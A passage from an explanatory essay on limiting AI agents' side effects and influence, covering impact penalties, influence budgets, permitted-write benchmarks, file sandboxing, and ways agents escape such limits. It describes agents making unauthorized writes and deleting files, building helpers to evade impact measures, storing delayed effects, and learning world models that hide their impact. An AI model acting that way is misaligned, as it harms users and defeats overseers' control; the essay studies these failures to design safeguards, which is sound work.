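Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the state is also stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. An office next to a hot server room is not stable in this sense, because heat from the servers can easily reach it.

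Their own experiment shows the problem. They simulated a service that recommends articles to ten types of user, and treated the users' preferences as delicate. An ordinary system gradually made its users more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But preferences still drifted, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated topics more often.

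An impact penalty would limit this kind of drift, but Carey points out that it also gives the agent a reason to control the office, because the office's distance from its baseline now affects the reward. If someone in the office opens a window, the agent may work against them. Carey therefore recommends path-specific objectives when the worry is manipulation and people should remain free to change, and impact penalties when any drift would be bad, whoever causes it. An influence budget falls between the two. While the agent is well within its budget, its influence isn't penalized and it has no reason to interfere with the office, but it gains that reason when it reaches the limit.

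Diagrams have two further weaknesses as a basis for limits. First, they give only a yes-or-no answer, and Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, leave how to quantify an agent's degree of influence to future work. Second, the answer can depend on how someone draws the diagram. Carey considers an agent that chooses whichever action has the highest predicted reward. The same physical system, behaving in the same way, can be drawn as pursuing either the reward itself or the prediction, which depends only on the present state and the action. The agent has a reason to shape its future surroundings in the first diagram but not in the second.

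Removing a motive also leaves the agent's influence unchanged. If an agent has the payroll password but no reason to use it, a new task or an attacker's instructions hidden in an email could give it one.

### Checking changes against a list

For software, an evaluator can check what an agent changed without judging its motives. SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, does this for emails, calendar events and support tickets. It compares each write, meaning any action that changes a record, with the task's list of permitted writes, which also specifies whether the agent may contact anyone outside the organization. The only unlisted write it allows is marking an email as read when the agent has also done something else with that email. One task asks the agent to answer a client's urgent complaint. Four of the eleven models tested wrote the reply but also commented on an internal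 ticket about the same problem, which a test that looked only for the reply would have missed.

Unauthorized writes occurred in 15.2 per cent of runs, and about half of those runs included one that outsiders could see, such as an email to the wrong person. Unauthorized writes occurred in 21 per cent of runs where related records were spread across several tools, and slightly more often where the target record belonged to a series or a thread.

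The models differed far more in how often they made unauthorized writes than in how often they met the goal. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 88.1 and 87.6 per cent of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized writes in 7.5 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 per cent. Across all eleven models, the rate of unauthorized writes ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent. Newer models have since replaced several of these, so the rates describe an earlier generation.

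All eleven had the same tools and started from the same records. If influence means what an agent could do with perfect skill, they all had the same influence on every record, and the difference between 5.5 and 25.9 per cent is entirely a difference in their effects.

Earlier benchmarks also measure effects. According to *Task Success Is Not Enough*, τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the intended one, and AppWorld, the closest predecessor, also checks for unexpected modifications. Comparing only final states can miss a change that the agent later reverses. If an agent cancels a meeting and then restores it, the final calendar looks right, but SABench would still count the cancellation. Everyone invited may already have received a notice of it.

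What a user has permitted is often unclear, even to people. Three volunteers judged 106 writes from the benchmark without seeing its verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. The other 28, about a quarter of the sample, had no clear majority. A more lenient rule that doesn't count extra changes to records the agent was already allowed to change lowers the overall rate only from 15.2 to 13.3 per cent, so most of the damage was outside those records.

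The researchers also instructed three models to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. On 115 of the harder tasks, unauthorized writes fell from 18–25 per cent of runs to 5–12 per cent, and the share of runs that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. An instruction leaves every tool available, so it reduces the agent's effects but not its influence.

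### Blocking changes instead of counting them

A list of permitted writes limits influence only if software blocks all other writes. Baheri and Wei's run-time shield similarly forbids certain types of tool call in certain states. Such a check should inspect the change itself rather than the command that causes it, as coding agents show.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting and other unwanted writes made up 44 per cent of the cases, deletions 39 per cent and leaked secrets 17 per cent. In 42 per cent, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40 per cent involved a permanent loss. Such reports show how protections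 fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents damage files, since nobody reports the sessions that go well.

Many of the agents had filters that compared each command with a list of patterns. A filter that blocks the usual delete command doesn't block the same deletion written in Python. One agent erased a user's entire home directory while trying to delete a file named "~", which is also the shorthand for that directory. A harmless-looking command to build a program can run hidden code that reads the user's passwords. Zhong and colleagues found that weaknesses in the software that runs the agent, including these filters, contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, and mistakes by the model contributed to 168.

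YoloFS is a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo it. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without the system and needed to consult the user less.

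Holding changes back reduces influence because the agent can alter the real files only in ways the user accepts. However, the user may approve a long list of changes without reading it. A list of permitted writes also does not prevent leaks, since reading a password changes no file and nobody can undo it, so YoloFS also controls which files the agent may open.

In the server room, a check would have to predict delayed effects, because each input takes two steps to reach the office. Suppose the agent wants to warm the server room as much as possible by the third step, and the designer wants the office to stay within 0.05 degrees of normal until then:

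| Method | Server room warms by | Office changes by up to |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.75 | 0.4 |
| Adjustable price on changes to the office | 1 and 1.375 in alternate rounds | 0 and 0.1 in alternate rounds |
| Path-specific objective with the office marked delicate | 1.75 | 0.4 |
| Check that blocks any input that would break the limit | 1.19 | 0.05 |

The check is the only one of these methods that can keep the limit every time, and it does so only if its model of the wall between the rooms is correct. If the designer had left the wall out of the model, the check would approve every input, and the office would warm by the full 0.4 degrees. The adjustable price would still respond to the warming, because it uses the measured temperature of the office.

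## Can an agent respect every limit and still have a large impact?

An agent can stay within a correctly measured limit on every dimension and still change something important. It may change how two dimensions relate to each other, or a total that no single limit covers. It may also act through another agent, or cause changes that appear after measurement ends.

### Influence on a relation

Suppose n is the toss of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1. The variable x1 is a copy of n. The variable x2 is also a copy if the agent chooses 0, but takes the opposite value if the agent chooses 1. (In this example x1 and x2 are not the room temperatures.)

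| Coin (n) | Agent's choice | x1 | x2 | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Whatever the agent chooses, each variable is 0 half the time. The agent therefore has zero bits of influence on either x1 or x2, but one bit of influence on whether they match.

People can care about whether two parts of the world state match. Suppose a building draws a random door code every morning, stores it in the lock and sends it to the staff. An agent that can add one to the code in the message controls whether anybody gets in, but it has no influence, in bits, on either number, since both stay random.

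The example uses a rule called exclusive-or. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) describes it as the standard case of synergy, which is information that variables provide only in combination.

The designer could make "the two codes match" a dimension with its own limit, but this works only for relations that somebody has thought of. Covering all other relations between two dimensions means limiting every pair, and 1,000 dimensions have 499,500 pairs. Those limits would still miss some influence on larger groups. Suppose x1 and x2 are separate coin tosses, and the agent decides only whether the number of ones among x1, x2 and x3 is odd or even. The agent then has no influence on any pair but one bit of influence on the three together. There are about 166 million groups of three, and about 10 to the power of 301 groups of all sizes.

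The hidden influence can also be large. *Quantifying synergistic information using intermediate stochastic variables* (2016) shows that N random bits have N − 1 independent exclusive-or relations that together carry no information about any single bit. An agent that could set all of these relations for 1,000 bits would have 999 bits of influence, but its measured influence on each bit separately would be zero.

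Information theorists have tried to sort such influence into parts. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide the information that a set of variables gives about another variable into what one variable alone reveals, what several variables repeat, and what only a combination reveals, called synergy. The number of parts rises from four for two variables to 18 for three and 166 for four, which *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) calls a "combinatorial explosion". Researchers also disagree about the sizes of the parts. For a variable that is 1 only when two fair coins both show 1, *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) finds 0.189 bits of synergy, while *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) finds 0.311 bits.

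A safety limit can cover every group of side dimensions without listing the groups. The agent's capacity to all the side dimensions together is at least as large as its capacity to any group of them, or to any relation within a group, so one cap on the joint capacity limits them all. This cap has the usual faults of a total, such as letting harmless switches use up the allowance, so it should supplement the separate limits rather than replace them. It also has to leave out the permitted dimensions, because the agent changes their relation to everything else by doing its job. If the agent may edit the message to staff but not the lock, the cap therefore doesn't cover whether the message matches the lock, and the designer still has to specify that relation separately.

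Another repair is to measure the agent's influence as if the coin's result were known. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) defines the strength of a causal link by how much the probabilities change when someone cuts the link and feeds the open end with random values. When the causes are independent, this equals the mutual information with the other causes known. For an agent that chooses 0 and 1 equally often,

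```
strength of the link to x1  =  I( choice; x1 | n )  =  0 bits
strength of the link to x2  =  I( choice; x2 | n )  =  1 bit
```

This correctly identifies x2 as the variable the agent alters. But the method can miss influence that travels by several routes. In an example from the same paper, a receiver takes a majority vote over several copies of one message. With three copies, cutting any one link changes nothing, although the three together carry a full bit. A designer who withdrew an agent's permissions one at a time could likewise conclude that none of them mattered.

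### Many small changes

Suppose an agent adjusts the thermostats in 10,000 homes. Each home's electricity use varies independently, with a standard deviation of one kilowatt, and the agent may change it by at most 0.01 standard deviations, or ten watts. If the agent uses its full allowance everywhere, the distance between the new state and the old one is

```
√( 10,000 × 0.01² )  =  1 standard deviation
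```

The effect on the total depends on the directions of the changes. If the agent adds ten watts to some homes and subtracts ten from others at random, the total typically changes by about one kilowatt. If it adds ten watts to every home, the total rises by 100 kilowatts, which is one standard deviation of the total. With a million homes, adding ten watts to each would raise the total by ten of its standard deviations.

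The formula from Naiff and Goel, which takes the largest single difference, gives 0.01 in both cases. The distance above is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect direction either. The change also barely affects joint capacity. Someone who read all 10,000 meters once would learn less than 0.2 bits about whether the agent had raised every home or none.

The best fix is to make the total a dimension with its own limit. In a linear system this takes little computation, because the largest change in any weighted sum is calculated the same way as the largest change in a single variable. If nobody knows which total will matter, the designer can tighten every limit instead. Keeping the total for 10,000 homes within ten kilowatts this way would mean limiting each home to one watt.

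Changes by several agents add up too. If eight agents are each allowed to warm an office by 0.1 degrees, together they can warm it by 0.8. The agents should therefore share one influence budget for each dimension.

### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow quickly. With the leaky exhaust, warming the server room by one degree warms the outdoor air by a millionth of a degree. This difference dies away in the linear model, but weather would magnify it. If it doubled every two days, it would reach about one degree after 40 days. Any action by the agent would then exceed a limit of less than a degree on the outdoor temperature at a given hour.

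Moral philosophy has a similar problem. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) argues that because everyday acts have such extensive long-run effects, ordinary rules against doing harm imply that people should do as little as possible.

A penalty has the opposite fault. Arbital points out that if every action will rearrange the atmosphere, an agent receives no larger penalty for rearranging it to suit itself, for example by deliberately causing a hurricane. The agent might also build a system to control the weather so that its later actions no longer disturb the atmosphere.

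Naiff and Goel therefore want impact measures to count only predictable effects. Empowerment does this if the calculation includes realistic uncertainty about the starting state. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that weather forecasts seem impossible beyond a fixed horizon, however small the initial uncertainty. Past that horizon, every action leads to the same spread of possible weather, so the agent has practically zero bits of influence over the weather. This is a reason to prefer repairing the coin example with the joint cap over treating every chance event as known, which would count the agent as influencing next year's storms.

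But what counts as predictable depends on who is predicting. A news report from the American Institute of Physics describes a method for finding the moments when a tiny disturbance can redirect a storm. Researchers applied it retrospectively to a severe tropical storm off Japan in 2020 and identified when and where the storm's path was most sensitive. An agent that could do this in advance would have real influence over a storm, but a designer with a poorer forecast would calculate that it had none. The calculation should therefore assume a forecaster at least as good as the agent.

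Arbital also raises the question of whether the rule would let an agent release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Suppose the poison will kill about ten people in a city of ten million. Each person's risk rises by only one in a million, which any practical limit on the agent's effect on a single person would allow. But the number of deaths is predictable, so a limit on that number would forbid the release. Totals and averages are often predictable when the individual events aren't, and a designer can limit the agent's effect on a season's average temperature without limiting its effect on the temperature on a particular day.

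If an agent isn't penalized for effects it cannot foresee, it also has a reason not to look for them. The operator would have to forecast those effects or require the agent to investigate before it acts.

### Acting through another agent

Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the proposal to track billions of variables, showed in a series of forum posts that an agent can escape some impact measures by building a helper, or subagent. In one of his examples, a robot gets a reward for reaching a blue button and a penalty for becoming more able to reach a red one. It starts eight moves from the red button. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot must take a 28-move detour to avoid the penalty.

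Instead, the first robot builds a second one, which walks down the short corridor in nine moves. This helper comes very close to the red button, but the penalty depends on how soon the first robot could get the button pressed, and that hasn't changed. The plan is worthwhile if building the helper takes fewer than 19 moves. It works only if the helper ignores orders. If the first robot could tell the helper to press the red button, it could get the button pressed sooner and would be penalized.

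The trick gets around limits on gaining abilities but not limits on losing them. An agent and its helper can together do at least as much as the agent alone, so the pair keeps any ability the agent keeps. But the pair may gain an ability that the agent alone does not. *Subagents and impact measures*, a summary of the results, concludes that this undermines the purpose of attainable utility preservation, which was to limit power, much more than the purpose of relative reachability.

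Measures of the world state are less exposed to delegation, because a thermometer in the office gives the same reading whoever warmed the room. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a definition of this type, based on whether an action changes designated parts of the outside world, such as databases, financial ledgers and security permissions, compared with doing nothing. Giving a helper new permissions would itself count as a change.

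This protection depends on the baseline. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that if each action is compared only with doing nothing at that moment, a helper defeats state measures as well. Once the helper exists, the agent does nothing, so it matches the baseline and incurs no penalty. If the baseline is instead a world where the agent never acted, the helper's changes still count.

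Krakovna replied that the predictions used with this baseline would include the helper's later effects on anything the measure tracks. Armstrong answered that the helper can control what the penalty measures very precisely. Building it might therefore give the agent a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the job.

An influence budget limits what the agent itself could do, so the agent can get around it by setting up something that acts independently. Suppose the cooling agent installs a program that runs the office radiator and takes no orders. If the designer then measures the agent's influence again, it will be no higher, even as the office heats up. A calculation made before the agent starts can avoid this problem, because installing the program is one of the agent's possible actions. But that calculation would need a model of every program the agent could write, which is realistic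 only if the agent can write very few. A better safeguard is to limit effects as well as influence, by comparing the office thermometer's reading with the never-acted baseline.

The designer could also count the agent and its helpers as one agent, but would then have to decide what counts as a helper. Armstrong gives the example of a boulder that the agent sets rolling. The boulder has no choices to include in the calculation, but the agent can still use it to carry out a plan. The rule is easier to apply to software, since an operator can place the agent's restrictions on every program it starts.

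An agent might also persuade a human to act for it, as Naiff and Goel note. A commenter on the forum post *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* warns that if human reactions don't count towards an agent's impact, the agent has an incentive to work through humans. Counting those reactions could lead the agent to prevent people from reacting, but the commenter doubts it would, because controlling people is itself a large effect.

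*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours that harm an absent team. When the researchers penalized harmful favours, the rate of harm among requests set up as traps fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5 per cent of favours instead of 77.5. The penalty applied to the agent that did the favour. The harm would not have counted against a limit on the requesting agent's own edits.

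Two agents can also hide each other's effects. In a case that Arbital credits to Armstrong, each of two agents would do the whole job if the other stopped, so each has almost no effect compared with doing nothing. Using a baseline in which neither agent acts fixes this.

### Effects that arrive late

An agent whose impact is measured over 90 days could schedule a deletion for day 91. If the period were longer, the agent could schedule the deletion later, and in a chaotic system the predictions would also be less accurate. A very short period would miss even more delayed effects. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime* compares the outside world only one step after the action, so it would miss the cooling agent's delayed effect on the office.

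However, a delayed effect has to be stored somewhere until it happens. The scheduled deletion exists as an entry in a list of pending jobs, and a future payment may exist as a signed contract. If the description of the world includes pending jobs and contracts, the designer can limit them before the effect occurs.

The store may be a dimension that the agent is allowed to change. In the counter-steering plan, for example, the server room holds the heat that later breaks the office limit. The designer therefore also needs to require that the final state be one from which every limit continues to hold after the agent stops. If the office limit is 0.1 degrees and the office is at its normal temperature, the server room could then be at most 0.5 degrees above normal when the agent stops.

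### A wrong or altered world model

Every measure of influence relies on a model to predict what the agent could do, and usually to predict the baseline too. A missing link in the model can hide an entire route of influence. If the model comes from the agent, it may also change as the agent learns.

An impact measure doesn't necessarily improve as the agent learns more. Arbital warns that an impact penalty may work well during training, when the agent's model connects each action to only a few variables, but fail once the agent learns that every action affects everything. By then the agent may be too capable to shut down. Naiff and Goel compare such changes in an agent's model to losing religious faith, after which a person no longer sees private blasphemy as momentous.

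Training may also favour a model that predicts too little impact. If the cooling agent's model underestimates how much heat passes through the wall, the agent can heat the server room further without appearing to break the office limit. Naiff and Goel think this incentive is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because the altered model helps the agent achieve its goal in the real world.

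The operator should therefore keep the model that calculates the limits out of the agent's control. Naiff and Goel suggest learning what counts as impact only after the world model is in place, and then leaving that model unchanged. This has the same drawback as freezing an encoder.

Overestimating an act's impact is safer than underestimating it. Naiff and Goel point out that an overestimate only makes the agent somewhat less useful, and that when two people disagree about an act's impact, a cautious designer can use the higher figure. The same rule would work for models that give different estimates, as long as at least one of them includes the route by which the impact occurs.

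Measurements can catch some of the remaining errors, as they do for Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty. If the office warms by more than the model allows, the operator knows that the model is wrong and which part to examine. But measurements reveal the error only after something has gone wrong, and they don't work if the agent can alter the thermometer.

### Which failures are specific to separate limits?

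Chaos, helpers, late effects and faulty models can defeat any impact measure, however it divides the world into variables. Separate limits make some of these problems easier to manage. For example, a designer can leave out the daily weather without relaxing the limit on the office, whereas in a single total the weather could outweigh everything else.

The coin and thermostat examples, by contrast, escape the limits because each limit applies to only one variable. Some measures of the whole state would detect them. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty compares the probabilities of complete lists of values. If the baseline in the coin example is choosing 0, then choosing 1 changes the probability of every possible pair by 0.5, so the penalty detects it. The changes in the 10,000 homes add up to 100 standard deviations, which is also easy to detect.

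Those measures still have the faults that make separate limits attractive. Unrelated variables dilute Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, and a plain sum doesn't show whether the homes' changes cancel. A designer can use both kinds of limit, with a tight ceiling on each important dimension and looser ones on the joint capacity and on the totals that matter. Exempting permitted dimensions is still a weakness, because an agent can use those dimensions to store a delayed effect or to break a relation with a protected dimension. For example, it can edit the door code in a message it is allowed to write.
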